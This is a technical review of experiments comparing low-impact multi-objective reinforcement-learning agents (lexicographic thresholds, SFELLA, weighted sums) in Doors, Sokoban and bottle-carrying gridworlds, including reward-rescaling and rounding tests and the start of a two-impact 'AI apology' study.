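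By the same formula, SFELLA should have done well in Sokoban, where the longer route scores 3.71 and the corner 2.13. Its average of 4.36 exactly matches 19 runs ending at 40 and 81 ending at −4. Smith and colleagues suggest in the preprint that getting impact right before pursuing the task may be especially important in Sokoban. A failure of learning seems more likely, since the formula favors the longer route once the agent knows what both routes are worth.

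A likely explanation is that the detour helps only if the agent completes it. Until the agent has learned to bring the box back, pushing it aside looks like a slower way of causing the same impact. The five-move route already has a positive score, so the agent has little reason to look further. TLO^A has to keep searching because it rejects the five-move route once it learns that the route's impact reward is below the threshold. When Smith and colleagues made the impact reward ten times larger, the agent using the equal-weight sum still pushed the box into the corner, although the longer route then had the higher total, 40 against 36.

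The results for ELA, or exponential loss aversion, also fit this explanation. ELA applies 1 − exp(−x) to gains as well as losses, so the corner scores −0.72 and the longer route 1. Its online average in Sokoban was 5.28. A run that never left the corner route could not have averaged more than −4, so at least some of ELA's runs must have found the detour. In Doors, ELA had the worst online score of the five, −9.33, probably because of how it treats gains. Task values of 41, 43 and 45 all round to 1 in ordinary computer arithmetic, so the agent has no reason to prefer a shorter route.

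### Differences during learning

Online scores are far below offline ones because the early episodes are close to random, and every wasted step lowers the score by one point. In Doors, SFELLA averaged 4.38 and TLO^A 3.87. The difference was statistically significant (p < 0.001), but it is only about half a step per episode, and both agents ended with the same policy.

The ranking of the two agents also changed between versions of the study. In the workshop paper by Smith and colleagues, TLO^A was slightly ahead in Doors, by 4.51 to 4.31. In Sokoban the workshop paper gives SFELLA 11.06 and TLO^A 10.91, while the journal article gives SFELLA −10.29 and TLO^A 10.76. The August 2022 preprint has the same figures as the journal article. The lead in Doors is small and switches between agents across versions, so it is weak evidence for either. In Sokoban, TLO^A's score barely changed, but SFELLA's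 fell by 21 points, which is harder to dismiss. SFELLA can fail there, since 81 of the journal's 100 runs apparently ended with the box in the corner, but the workshop score suggests that the failure depends on details of the training set-up.

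## The bottle gridworlds: side effects that happen by chance

In Doors and Sokoban, a given route always does the same damage. In the other two gridworlds, BreakableBottles and UnbreakableBottles, the agent sometimes drops a bottle by chance when it does the task the quickest way. It therefore has to weigh the time it would probably save against the risk of a side effect.

### Two bottles and five cells

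Both worlds are a line of five cells with a source of bottles at one end and a destination at the other. The agent can carry one or two bottles and delivers them by stepping onto the destination. The episode ends when it has delivered two. While it carries two, it has a 10% chance of dropping one on each of the three cells in between. Its only actions are moving left, moving right and picking up a bottle, so it has no way to put a bottle down. The documentation for MO-Gymnasium's *Breakable-Bottles*, a public version of these worlds that Klassert contributed, lists the same three actions.

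In BreakableBottles a dropped bottle breaks and stays on the ground, while in UnbreakableBottles the agent can pick it up again. Both environments use the same rewards. The task reward is −1 for each time step and +25 for each bottle delivered, and the impact reward falls by 1 when a bottle lands on the ground. The hidden score R* equals the task reward minus 50 for every bottle on the ground at the end.

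The state consists of the agent's position, the number of bottles it is carrying, the number it has delivered, and which of the three middle cells have a dropped bottle on them. That makes 5 × 3 × 2 × 8 = 240 states. Because the state includes the dropped bottles, the agent can always tell how much impact it has caused. The descriptions of Doors and Sokoban don't make clear whether the agent can do so in those environments.

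Smith and colleagues again describe the impact reward in two ways, as a penalty while a bottle is on the ground and as a change in potential. Their learning curves for BreakableBottles fit the second description. The first episodes last so long that the average task reward is far below zero, yet the average impact per episode stays within about 0.6 of zero. A penalty on every step after a breakage would have made it much more negative.

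### The risk of carrying two

Carrying the bottles one at a time takes 14 steps, two to pick them up and twelve to walk to the destination, back, and to the destination again. This is risk-free and scores 50 − 14 = 36. Carrying both at once takes six steps and scores 44 if nothing falls. The chance that nothing falls is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729, so the agent drops at least one bottle in 27.1% of trips.

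The effect of a drop depends on the world. In UnbreakableBottles, the agent needs one extra step to pick the bottle up. It drops 0.3 bottles per trip on average, so its average score is 44 − 0.3 = 43.7. In BreakableBottles, it can deliver the surviving bottle and go back for a replacement, which takes 15 steps in all and gives a task reward of 35 and an R* of −15.

| Plan | Average task reward | Expected impact | Average R* |
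|---|---|---|---|
| One bottle at a time, either world | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Both together, breakable | 41.6 | −0.271 | 28.0 |
| Both together, unbreakable | 43.7 | 0 | 43.7 |

These figures are calculated from the rules, assuming that the agent also loses a point for the last step, which it apparently does not in Doors and Sokoban. The trained agents' scores of 36.00 and 43.70 match them exactly. The second match also supports the assumption that the agent risks a drop once on each of the three cells.

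The first breakage lowers the impact score by one point, so the expected impact of carrying two bottles is minus the probability of a breakage. A threshold on impact therefore limits that probability. Any threshold above −0.271 and no higher than 0 rules out carrying two breakable bottles. A threshold of −0.3 allows it, and the agent would break a bottle in about 27% of episodes while staying within its limit.

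*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that must obey explicit norms, describes the same selection rule as a series of filters that discard actions one objective at a time. The paper calls the choice of threshold "somewhat arbitrary", but here the threshold is easy to interpret. A designer who would accept one breakage in ten trips can set it at −0.1.

In BreakableBottles, when the agent stands at the source with two bottles, the filter's threshold rules out walking to the destination as too risky. The agent waits instead, since waiting has no impact, and the estimated task value of holding two bottles falls by a point for each step it waits. The agent therefore learns from the task reward not to pick up a second bottle when it already holds one, because doing so only wastes time.

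The threshold also applies afresh in each cell, to the risk that remains:

| Position with two bottles in hand | Chance of a drop ahead | Walks on with a threshold of −0.15? |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 27.1% | No |
| First middle cell | 19% | No |
| Second middle cell | 10% | Yes |
| Third middle cell | 0% | Yes |

An agent that refuses to set out would therefore finish the trip if one or two exploratory moves took it to the second middle cell, because the risk from its earlier moves no longer affects its choice.

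This step-by-step view does not change the best plan in the bottle worlds, but it can in other tasks, such as the trading trip that Ding and colleagues simulated, which has an 88% success threshold. For each leg, the trader can choose a slow route that always succeeds, a faster one that succeeds 90% of the time, or a teleport that succeeds 85% of the time. The trader takes the faster route back because it clears the threshold. The trader then has to take the slow route out, because two 90% legs succeed only 81% of the time. This trip takes 19.9 time units on average. Flying out quickly and back slowly succeeds just as often and takes 14.5, because the slow route adds less time on the return leg.

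The trader has to compare whole journeys to find the better plan. Ding (2022), in *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making*, did this with options, which are commitments to a course of action over several steps. The method is guaranteed to reach the best policy on this problem, but Ding found that it does not scale to more complex ones.

Chance also makes the risk estimates fluctuate. If the risk of a whole trip is a single estimate that starts at its true value of −0.271 and is updated with a learning rate of 0.1, ten trips in a row without a breakage shrink it to −0.094. This happens about 4% of the time. An agent with a threshold of −0.1 would then start carrying two bottles until the next breakage corrected the estimate. With a threshold of −0.01, this would take more than thirty trips in a row without a breakage, so a tighter threshold also makes a lucky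 run less likely to mislead the agent.

### Scores at the original reward sizes

The agents are the same as in Doors and Sokoban, and so are the two kinds of score.

| Agent | Breakable, offline | Unbreakable, offline | Breakable, online | Unbreakable, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLO^A (lexicographic) | 36.00 | 43.63 | 1.81 | 27.09 |
| SFELLA | 36.00 | 43.64 | 6.54 | 27.99 |
| Equal-weight sum | 27.42 | 43.70 | 1.48 | 28.76 |
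| SEBA | 25.90 | 43.70 | 1.43 | 28.71 |
| ELA | not given | not given | 4.08 | 16.35 |

In BreakableBottles, TLO^A and SFELLA both learned to carry one bottle at a time. Their average of exactly 36.00 over 10,000 scored episodes means they broke almost no bottles.

SFELLA reached this policy without a threshold. By its formula, carrying both bottles scores 3.75 for the task and −0.31 for the expected impact, a total of 3.44, while carrying one at a time scores 3.61. The logarithm makes the gain from finishing early so small that a 27% risk outweighs it.

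For the equal-weight sum, carrying both bottles is worth 41.6 − 0.3 = 41.3, well above 36, so the agent hurries. Its R* of 27.42 is slightly below the 28.0 in the table of plans, possibly because some agents went back for a replacement after breaking a bottle and carried two again. This saves steps on average but risks further breakages, and an agent that always did it would average an R* of about 24. A second breakage lowers R* by another 50, but it doesn't increase the agent's impact penalty if the impact reward is −1 however many bottles are broken, as its description suggests.

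Hurrying saves about 5.6 points on average but breaks a bottle 27.1% of the time, so it is a mistake here only because the hidden penalty for a broken bottle is more than about 20 points.

SEBA did no better than the plain sum. It has an extra weakness when side effects happen by chance, because squaring a fraction makes it smaller. An expected impact of −0.271 becomes a penalty of only 0.07, so SEBA penalizes a 27% risk of breakage less than the plain sum does. ELA, which scores task values of 36 and 44 almost the same, avoided risk and did fairly well online in BreakableBottles, but it had by far the worst score in UnbreakableBottles, where speed matters and drops are harmless.

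### What priority costs when the agent can undo the harm

In UnbreakableBottles, ranking impact first barely lowered the score after learning. TLO^A scored 43.63, 0.07 below the equal-weight sum. If one run out of 100 had settled on carrying one bottle at a time, that would explain the gap.

The loss is small because the agent regains its lost point when it picks up the bottle. Its expected impact over a whole episode is zero whether it carries one bottle or two, so the task reward breaks the tie in favor of two. If the impact reward penalized every drop and gave no points for repairs, carrying two would have an expected impact of −0.3. A lexicographic agent with a tighter threshold would then carry one bottle at a time and lose 7.7 points per episode to prevent harm that takes one step to repair.

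Giving one objective priority lowered the score during learning. TLO^A averaged 27.09 online, against 28.76 for the sum. This is likely because the agent has to learn that it will pick up what it drops. Until its Q-table reflects that the lost point comes back, the agent treats a drop as a permanent loss and avoids carrying two bottles.

However, UnbreakableBottles is a weak test of whether an agent cares about side effects. Picking up a dropped bottle takes one step, while leaving it and fetching another takes several, so even an agent that ignored impact would pick it up. The world is more useful for measuring excess caution. Once the agents have finished learning, caution raises the score by about 8.6 points per episode where bottles break and lowers it by less than 0.1 where they don't.

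### Stalling during learning

TLO^A and SFELLA finished with the same policy in BreakableBottles, but SFELLA scored 4.7 points more per episode while learning it. Smith and colleagues trace much of the gap to some runs in which TLO^A's task reward levelled off around episode 2,000 and caught up with SFELLA's only around episode 4,000.

They attribute this to exploration. An agent that is still trying actions at random sometimes ends up in a state where every action that would finish the task carries an unacceptable risk of impact. Their example is an agent that has picked up two bottles, can't let one go, and won't walk to the destination with both. In one sentence of their discussion, they attribute the stalling to TLO^A putting task reward ahead of impact. This must be a slip, because the agent's definition has the opposite order, and in the next sentence they describe the agent as mostly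 indifferent to task reward while it learns about impact.

The choice at the source with two breakable bottles in hand looks like this once the agent knows the risk:

| Action | Future impact Q^A | Task value Q^P |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to the destination | −0.271 | 43.6 |
| Wait | 0 | falls with every step of waiting |

With a threshold of −0.1, for example, only waiting passes the filter. The agent then waits even if the task value of waiting falls to −100 or −1,000, because it never compares that value with the task value of walking.

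The exploration schedule fits the timing of the recovery. If the temperature fell evenly, it was about 0.63 at episode 2,000 and 0.04 at episode 4,000. With three actions in a clear order, softmax-t picks the worst about 3% of the time at the first temperature and practically never at the second. So around episode 2,000, the agent still occasionally picks up a second bottle by accident, but it makes bad-looking moves so rarely that it takes a long time to get out of the resulting trap. By episode 4,000, it no longer falls into the trap. Smith and colleagues also attribute the recovery to the decline in exploration.

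SFELLA does not get stuck waiting, because its score always gives some weight to task reward. When it holds two bottles, walking to the destination scores about 3.5, while the score for waiting keeps falling, so it soon walks on.

### When stalling is a fault

Whether stalling is a problem depends on what the two rewards stand for. If a minimum level of safety is required and the task is optional, Smith and colleagues think the stalling agent's policy is probably optimal. They would prefer SFELLA if a loss on either objective were dangerous, or if the agent had to learn quickly. Many owners would want a delivery robot to stop when it cannot proceed safely, but a robot carrying medicine may do harm by waiting.

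Waiting is the wrong choice in the bottle world by the designer's own score, R*. An agent at the source with two breakable bottles can expect about 30 more points of R* if it walks on, even after allowing for the possible 50-point penalty, while waiting loses a point per step. Even if waiting lost no points, the penalty for a broken bottle would have to exceed about 160 points before waiting became the better choice.

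The extra caution also did not make TLO^A safer while it learned. Its impact scores trailed SFELLA's by roughly 100 to 200 episodes until both levelled off. This may be partly because an agent stalled at the source occasionally explores onto the first middle cell, where it may drop a bottle, and then usually turns back. Each attempt carries the same 10% risk, so the stalled agent can face more chances of a breakage than one that walks straight across. Breakage, which the threshold should prevent, is also one of the main ways a stall ends, because the agent then has only one bottle left to carry, no longer risks dropping anything, and finishes the delivery.

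The agent made its mistake earlier, when it picked up the second bottle, and a threshold cannot correct this afterwards because neither world offers a safe way back. An action for returning a bottle to the source would give a stalled agent a harmless move toward finishing the task. An agent that chose between complete plans before touching a bottle, as with Ding's options, would also never end up halfway through a plan it rejects.

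Smith and colleagues suggest that the agent ask a person for help if its non-linear rule excludes an action that would be best under a plain sum and it has no other usable plan. It need not ask when both rules lead to the same choice, even if that choice is to do nothing. An agent stuck with two bottles meets the condition, since walking on is best under the sum but violates the threshold, and waiting never finishes the task. A person could take one of the bottles. But in these experiments the agent gets stuck mostly because it is exploring, so during training it would repeatedly ask for help with a mistake that the finished policy does not make.

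## Changing the size of the rewards: thresholds, smooth penalties and weighted sums

TLO^A did well in all four gridworlds, but its threshold was tuned to rewards of one particular size. Reward sizes are largely a matter of convention. A designer could give 50 or 5,000 points for reaching the goal, and could record an open door as −1 or −100. In *A brief review of the reasons multi-objective RL could be important*, Smith, Pihlakas and Klassert call setting a relative scale between objectives "unavoidable" and count it among the field's unsolved problems.

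Smith and colleagues tested the effect of reward scale by running their comparison under nine conditions. One used the original rewards, four multiplied the task reward by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100, and four multiplied the impact reward by the same factors. Each agent had the same number of runs and episodes as before. R* kept its original scale, so scores from different conditions are comparable. The threshold evidently didn't change either. Smith and colleagues predicted that TLO^A would perform worse when the impact reward was rescaled, and that smooth rules such as SFELLA would be less affected.

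### How scale enters each rule

Suppose the experimenter multiplies the task reward by p and the impact reward by k. The agents then choose as follows, where C is the threshold and f is SFELLA's function, which is logarithmic for gains and exponential for losses.

| Agent | What it maximizes |
|---|---|
| Equal-weight sum | p Q^P + k Q^A |
| SEBA | p Q^P − (k Q^A)² |
| SFELLA | f(p Q^P) + f(k Q^A) |
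| TLO^A | min(k Q^A, C), with ties broken by p Q^P |

The weighted-sum agent's choice depends only on the ratio k/p. Multiplying impact by 100 gives the same weight, 100, as multiplying the task reward by 0.01, so the nine conditions test only five different weights.

For TLO^A, clipping k Q^A at C ranks actions the same way as clipping Q^A at C/k, so multiplying the impact reward by 10 has the same effect as moving the threshold ten times closer to zero. A designer who changes the unit of impact has to change the threshold by the same factor.

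SEBA squares the factor, so ten times the impact reward means a hundred times the penalty.

SFELLA's logarithm makes it respond more to ratios of task values than to differences. When impact is multiplied by k, one point of impact lowers the score by exp(k) − 1, and the agent accepts the harm only if the task value plus one grows enough to make up for it. It must grow more than fivefold at the original scale (k = 1), but only by 11% at k = 0.1 and 1% at k = 0.01.

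### Rescaling the task reward

These are the offline scores.

| World | Agent | × 0.01 | × 0.1 | Original | × 10 | × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | TLO^A | 36.00 | 36.00 | 36.00 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| | SFELLA | 36.00 | 36.00 | 36.00 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| | Equal-weight sum | 36.00 | 35.84 | 27.42 | 27.29 | 16.25 |
| Doors | TLO^A | 43.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| | SFELLA | 43.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
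| | Equal-weight sum | 43.00 | 43.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 |
| Sokoban | TLO^A | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| | SFELLA | 40.00 | 32.52 | 4.36 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| | Equal-weight sum | 40.00 | −4.00 | −4.00 | −4.00 | −4.00 |
| UnbreakableBottles | TLO^A | 43.61 | 43.63 | 43.63 | 43.63 | 43.65 |
| | SFELLA | 43.59 | 43.63 | 43.64 | 43.64 | 33.23 |
| | Equal-weight sum | 43.61 | 43.70 | 43.70 | 43.70 | 43.70 |

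TLO^A's scores barely change because the agent uses task values only to rank actions. If one action is worth 42 and another −20, multiplying both by 100 leaves their order the same. This holds throughout learning if the tables start at zero, because every estimate in the task table then grows by the same factor. Exploration doesn't change either, since softmax-t depends only on how the actions rank. TLO^A's five columns are therefore in effect five repetitions of one experiment, and they differ only by chance. The variant with a second threshold on task reward would lose this property, because rescaling the rewards changes how hard it is to reach a fixed threshold such as 40.

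An agent using the weighted sum accepts more impact as the task reward grows, because the effective weight on impact shrinks. Based on the task values of the routes, the weight must exceed 2 in Doors and 6 in Sokoban for the agent to prefer the low-impact route. In BreakableBottles it must exceed about 20, because carrying both bottles gains 5.6 points on average with a 27% risk of one point of impact.

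Yet in BreakableBottles the weighted-sum agent was almost always careful with a weight of only 10 (the task reward multiplied by 0.1), probably because the learning rate was fixed. At that weight, in units of the original task reward, carrying both bottles is worth 44 if nothing breaks and 25 if something does, or about 38.9 on average. Three breakages in a row pull the estimate down to 35.1, below the 36 for carrying bottles one at a time. The agent then switches to carrying one at a time and, once exploration is nearly over, never collects the evidence that would raise the estimate again. Any three trips in a row have a 2% chance of causing this, so it is almost certain to happen over thousands of trips. With a weight of 1, it would take thirteen breakages in a row.

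SFELLA kept its scores in three worlds over nearly the whole range, as its formula implies. When the task value is large, ln(p x + 1) is close to ln p + ln x, and the ln p adds the same amount to every option. Other smooth rules did worse. ELA flattens out near 1, so it barely distinguishes between large task values. In the workshop paper, Smith and colleagues report that ELA's average score during learning in Doors fell from 3.20 to −27.93 when they multiplied the task reward by 100. LELA, which adds x to ELA's formula, grows in a straight line and so behaves much like a weighted sum with an impact weight of 2.7. That weight is enough for Doors at the original reward size, where LELA's online score was 8.63, but not for Sokoban, where it was −14.97.

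A few entries in the table are probably low because of single bad runs. The sum with its task reward multiplied by 100 is the same agent as the sum with its impact reward multiplied by 0.01, yet they scored 16.25 and 26.38 in BreakableBottles. If one run in a hundred never finished the task and lost about 1,000 points per episode, the average would fall by about ten. SFELLA's 33.23 in UnbreakableBottles is also about ten points below the neighboring entries.

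### Rescaling the impact reward

| World | Agent | × 0.01 | × 0.1 | Original | × 10 | × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | TLO^A | 17.32 | 27.58 | 36.00 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| | SFELLA | 7.01 | 16.02 | 36.00 | 36.00 | 36.00 |
| | Equal-weight sum | 26.38 | 27.51 | 27.42 | 35.75 | 36.00 |
| Doors | TLO^A | 25.00 | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| | SFELLA | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
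| | Equal-weight sum | 25.00 | 25.00 | 25.00 | 43.00 | 43.00 |
| Sokoban | TLO^A | −4.00 | −4.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| | SFELLA | −4.00 | −4.00 | 4.36 | 40.00 | 40.00 |
| | Equal-weight sum | −4.00 | −4.00 | −4.00 | −4.00 | 40.00 |
| UnbreakableBottles | TLO^A | 43.70 | 43.70 | 43.63 | 43.12 | 37.80 |
| | SFELLA | 43.70 | 43.70 | 43.64 | 43.55 | 39.37 |
| | Equal-weight sum | 43.70 | 43.70 | 43.70 | 43.70 | 43.62 |

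When the impact reward shrinks, the lexicographic agent leaves doors open, pushes the box into the corner and breaks bottles. An open door's impact of −0.1 or −0.01 no longer crosses the threshold, so the agent treats every route as equally safe and takes the fastest, even though it ranks impact first.

The scores show that an impact of −0.1 passed the threshold in Doors and Sokoban, and that an expected impact of −0.271 did not pass in BreakableBottles. If all four worlds used the same threshold, it lay between −0.271 and −0.1.

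SFELLA fails at almost the same points, as expected from its exchange rates. With the impact reward multiplied by 0.1, it accepts a point of harm for an 11% rise in task value. Leaving the doors open raises the value by less than 5%, so the agent closes them. The corner route in Sokoban raises it by 15%, so the agent pushes the box into the corner. With a multiplier of 0.01, it accepts the harm in both worlds.

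Enlarging the impact reward has the opposite effect on TLO^A. In UnbreakableBottles with impact multiplied by 100, it scored 37.80, which is consistent with about three quarters of the runs settling on carrying one bottle at a time. Its average score during learning fell from 27.09 to 14.60. Carrying two bottles still has no expected impact, but the agent's estimate of that impact fluctuates around zero, and the fluctuations grow with the reward while the threshold stays the same. A drop that the agent has not yet fully learned to repair is then enough to push the estimate past the threshold and rule out carrying two.

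Whether an agent becomes overcautious seems to depend on how large an error in the impact estimate it can tolerate. For each setting, the table below lists the largest expected impact, in original units, at which the agent would still carry two bottles, calculated from the rules.

| Agent and setting | Impact it tolerates | Offline score, UnbreakableBottles |
|---|---|---|
| TLO^A, original | 0.1 to 0.27 | 43.63 |
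| Sum, impact × 100 | 0.077 | 43.62 |
| SFELLA, impact × 10 | 0.017 | 43.55 |
| TLO^A, impact × 10 | 0.01 to 0.027 | 43.12 |
| SFELLA, impact × 100 | 0.0017 | 39.37 |
| TLO^A, impact × 100 | 0.001 to 0.0027 | 37.80 |

The scores fall as the tolerance shrinks, whichever rule the agent uses. The weighted-sum agent tolerates some harm even at a weight of 100, because carrying two bottles gains 7.7 task points, which can outweigh a small expected harm.

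### Why Sokoban resists smooth rules

SFELLA's seemingly erratic results in Sokoban follow the score the agent gives the corner route. The last column below shows how many of the 100 runs ended on the longer route, calculated from the average scores.

| Agent and setting | Corner route | Longer route | Runs on the longer route |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFELLA, task × 100 | 6.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| SFELLA, original | 2.1 | 3.7 | 19 |
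| SFELLA, task × 0.1 | 0.005 | 1.6 | 83 |
| SFELLA, task × 0.01 | −1.3 | 0.3 | 100 |
| Sum, impact × 10 | 36 | 40 | 0 |
| Sum, impact × 100 | −54 | 40 | 100 |

In all six settings the longer route has the higher score, but the agents found it reliably only when the corner route scored below zero. If the tables start at zero, as they usually do, the agent values an untried action at about zero, so it looks for another route only when the corner route has a negative score. A penalty large enough to make the longer route optimal may therefore still be too small to make the agent find it. In Sokoban, a weight above 6 makes the longer route optimal, and a weight above 46 makes the agent find it.

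### A weighted sum with a weight of 100

One setting of the plain sum, with impact multiplied by 100, avoids all these failures. It matches the original TLO^A after learning in all four worlds, and its average during learning is higher in each. The last column shows results with the task reward multiplied by 0.01, which is a second run of the same weighted sum.

| World | Offline, TLO^A | Offline, sum × 100 | Online, TLO^A | Online, sum × 100 | Online, same sum again |
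|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 36.00 | 36.00 | 1.81 | 6.05 | 6.01 |
| Doors | 43.00 | 43.00 | 3.87 | 3.95 | 4.05 |
| Sokoban | 40.00 | 40.00 | 10.76 | 10.86 | 10.82 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 43.63 | 43.62 | 27.09 | 27.42 | 27.31 |

Smith and colleagues did not test this comparison for significance. They tested agents against each other under the same condition, so they compared the weighted sum with a weight of 100 to a TLO^A whose impact reward was also 100 times too large for its threshold.

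The task-rescaling runs repeat one TLO^A experiment five times, so their spread gives a rough idea of the noise. TLO^A's online averages ranged from 3.85 to 4.09 in Doors and from 10.76 to 10.88 in Sokoban, and both versions of the sum fall within those ranges. In UnbreakableBottles the averages ranged from 26.98 to 27.15, so the sum's lead of 0.2 to 0.3 is probably real but tiny. In BreakableBottles they never exceeded 1.96, and the sum's lead of more than four points is too large to be chance.

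That lead probably comes from the stalling described earlier. Under the weighted sum, walking on with two breakable bottles is worth about 43.6 − 27.1 = 16.5, and each step of waiting subtracts another point, so the agent walks on. With the same weight, however, it avoids picking up two bottles to begin with.

The weight of 100 is the largest of the five that Smith and colleagues tried, and it comes out best partly because they could use the hidden score, R*, to choose among them. A designer without R* would not know to choose it. But whoever tuned TLO^A's threshold had a similar advantage, so this comparison is fairer than the original one between a tuned threshold and an untuned weight of 1. A weight of 100 also penalizes impact more heavily than the designer's own view of the harm, since R* treats one unit of impact as worth 10 to 50 units of task reward, depending on the world, according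 to the preprint by Smith and colleagues. SEBA and SFELLA also reached almost the same offline scores as TLO^A in all four worlds when the impact reward was ten times larger, so every rule in the comparison had at least one setting that worked.

The table cannot show the ranked agent's remaining advantage, which is that its impact limit holds however large the task reward becomes.

### The researchers' own reading

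Smith and colleagues compare SFELLA and TLO^A mainly on their scores during learning. For the sixteen conditions with a rescaled impact reward, they report five significant wins and two losses for SFELLA in the text, but their table has six wins and two losses. They also write that SFELLA never did worse than TLO^A in BreakableBottles, but when the impact reward was multiplied by 100, SFELLA scored −3.49 and TLO^A scored −0.48, a significant loss for SFELLA. For the sixteen conditions with a rescaled task reward, the table has ten wins and five losses for SFELLA.

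The wins and losses in these counts vary greatly in size. With 100 runs each, a gap of 0.2 points in Sokoban counts as a highly significant win. SFELLA's biggest win under impact rescaling was in Doors at a factor of 0.1, where it scored 8.29 and TLO^A, whose threshold had stopped working, scored −0.63. Its biggest losses, of more than 20 points, were in Sokoban under task rescaling. In the workshop paper, Smith and colleagues reported a score of about 10.8 for SFELLA in Sokoban under the same conditions, but the journal article gives about −11, so the total count depends heavily on which version of the experiment one uses.

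Smith and colleagues predicted that smooth rules would cope better with rescaling. They call the support for this prediction mixed in one passage and describe the results as contrary to it in another, but their conclusion still presents the results as evidence that SFELLA responds better to rescaling. Their explanation is that a threshold protects against outsized rewards by ignoring them. They consider SFELLA the better choice when an agent should react to unusually high stakes, by taking some risk for a very large reward or becoming very careful when the penalty is very large.

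A separate experiment supports the claim about large rewards. An agent moved between tiles that supplied food, drink or gold, and collecting one resource used up others. The experiment compared SFELLA with MORE, an earlier exponential rule that makes the same choices as ELA. When a visit to the gold tile yielded 16 times its original value, the SFELLA agent spent about 258 of the last 5,000 steps there and the MORE agent spent 40. The SFELLA agent gave up a little food and drink in exchange. Both rules are smooth, and the experiment did not include TLO^A, so it doesn't show how a threshold would have performed.

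Whether an agent should risk more side effects for a larger task reward depends on what the reward measures. A robot that risks breaking something to deliver urgent medicine is acting sensibly. But if the reward is large only because someone chose a different unit, the agent's behavior should not change, and the ranked agent's insensitivity to reward size is useful.

SFELLA has no threshold or explicit weight, but it still depends on the scale of the rewards. Smith and colleagues designed it for values between about −3 and 3, but task values in the gridworlds reach the forties. They suggest dividing each objective by its average distance from zero, and perhaps letting the agent learn that average, but they did not try this. It could be awkward for impact, because the average depends on the agent's behavior. A careful agent that almost never causes harm would have a very small average impact,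 and dividing by it would inflate the penalty for the next accident.

### Transforming each reward

SFELLA normally transforms Q-values. In the preprint, Smith and colleagues also tried transforming each reward as it arrived, a test that the journal article leaves out. With this change, SFELLA no longer outperformed TLO^A in BreakableBottles and did much worse in Doors. The researchers had expected the agent to be more cautious, and suggested that it might have been unable to explore.

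A simpler explanation follows from the formula. The 50 points for the goal shrink to 3.93, but the loss of one point per step grows to 1.72, so the step penalty dominates. In Doors, closing both doors takes two more steps, which subtracts 3.44. Opening a door loses 1.72 and closing it regains only 0.69, so the impact rewards no longer cancel. The agent therefore scores −6.4 if it leaves the doors open and −9.1 if it closes them. The same happens in Breakable bottles, where fetching the bottles one at a time takes eight more steps, while a 27% risk of a breakage subtracts only about half a point. Smith and colleagues report that SFELLA did fail on impact in this world with the original rewards.

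### Rounding the values

Smith and colleagues suspected that SFELLA learned faster than TLO^A in BreakableBottles because SFELLA's scores change smoothly with both objectives. TLO^A ignores differences in impact above its threshold, and it ignores task reward until an action meets the threshold. To test this explanation, they rounded the Q-values of one objective to the nearest multiple of a step size before applying SFELLA's formula. If smoothness was the cause, coarser steps should make SFELLA learn more like TLO^A. The table gives online scores for step sizes of 0.01, 1 and 100.

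| World | TLO^A | Impact, 0.01 | Impact, 1 | Impact, 100 | Task, 0.01 | Task, 1 | Task, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BreakableBottles | 1.82 | 6.61 | 4.08 | 1.39 | 6.47 | 6.37 | −40.38 |
| Doors | 3.96 | 4.02 | 4.64 | −1.02 | 3.96 | 3.80 | −39.01 |
| Sokoban | 10.80 | −18.01 | −18.60 | −48.86 | −17.91 | −20.83 | −23.52 |
| UnbreakableBottles | 27.10 | 27.94 | 28.77 | 28.72 | 27.91 | 27.79 | −8.23 |

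Scores fell at the coarsest rounding steps, and Smith and colleagues take this as confirmation. But the steepest falls come from rounding task values to the nearest 100. In these worlds every finishing route is worth less than 50, so all of them round to zero and the agent can't tell a quick delivery from a slow one. TLO^A doesn't have this problem, because it compares unrounded task values whenever its options tie on impact.

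Rounding impact to the nearest whole point acts more like a threshold, because it treats small expected harms as zero. In BreakableBottles the score fell from 6.61 to 4.08 because a 27% risk of a breakage now rounds to zero, but it was still well above the score of TLO^A. In Doors and UnbreakableBottles the score rose slightly, probably because the agent stopped reacting to harms that it had not yet learned to repair.

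Sokoban adds little to the test. SFELLA scored about −18 there even with the finest steps, although Smith and colleagues had rescaled its rewards by 0.01 to help it. If they shrank both rewards, the penalty for moving a box would have become too small to matter, which would explain the failure.

The comparison also favors TLO^A because its single step was at a threshold tuned for these worlds, while Smith and colleagues varied only the size of SFELLA's steps and left them centered on zero. They suggest that SFELLA might recover if the positions of its steps were tuned in the same way, starting from TLO^A's threshold, but they did not run that experiment.

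## An agent with two impact objectives that adjusts after complaints

In the experiments so far, the researchers set TLO^A's threshold before training and used a single impact reward for every kind of disturbance. But one owner may worry about the furniture and another about a pet. In *AI apology*, Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2023) gave a low-impact agent two separate impact rewards and let it change its thresholds after a person reacted badly. Dazeley and Vamplew worked on both this study and the 2021 experiments.

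### A table and a cat

In the gridworld, a robot has to collect rubbish in a living room and return home. It earns 50 points for finishing and loses one point per step. The table reward falls by 50 if the robot moves the table, and recovers if the robot puts it back. The cat reward falls by 50 if the robot runs over the cat's tail, which it cannot undo.

Doors, Sokoban and the bottle worlds all have a safe way to finish the task. In the living room, every route does some harm, so that the agent has something to apologize for. Harland and colleagues built two layouts. In room A, the quick route displaces the table but spares the cat, while a 15-step route spares the table but not the cat. In room B, the quick route spares the table and the 15-step route spares the cat.

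### Ranking three objectives

The agent extends the earlier variant with thresholds on both objectives. It clips all three values at their thresholds and compares actions on the task first, then the table, then the cat. If the actions tie on all three, it compares the unclipped values in the same order. Ranking the task first reverses the order used in TLO^A.

Each threshold has only two possible values, and the lower one in effect switches the threshold off. The task threshold is either 35, which the 15-step route earns, or −1000, which every action meets. The table and cat thresholds are either 0, which rules out harm, or −50, which allows it.

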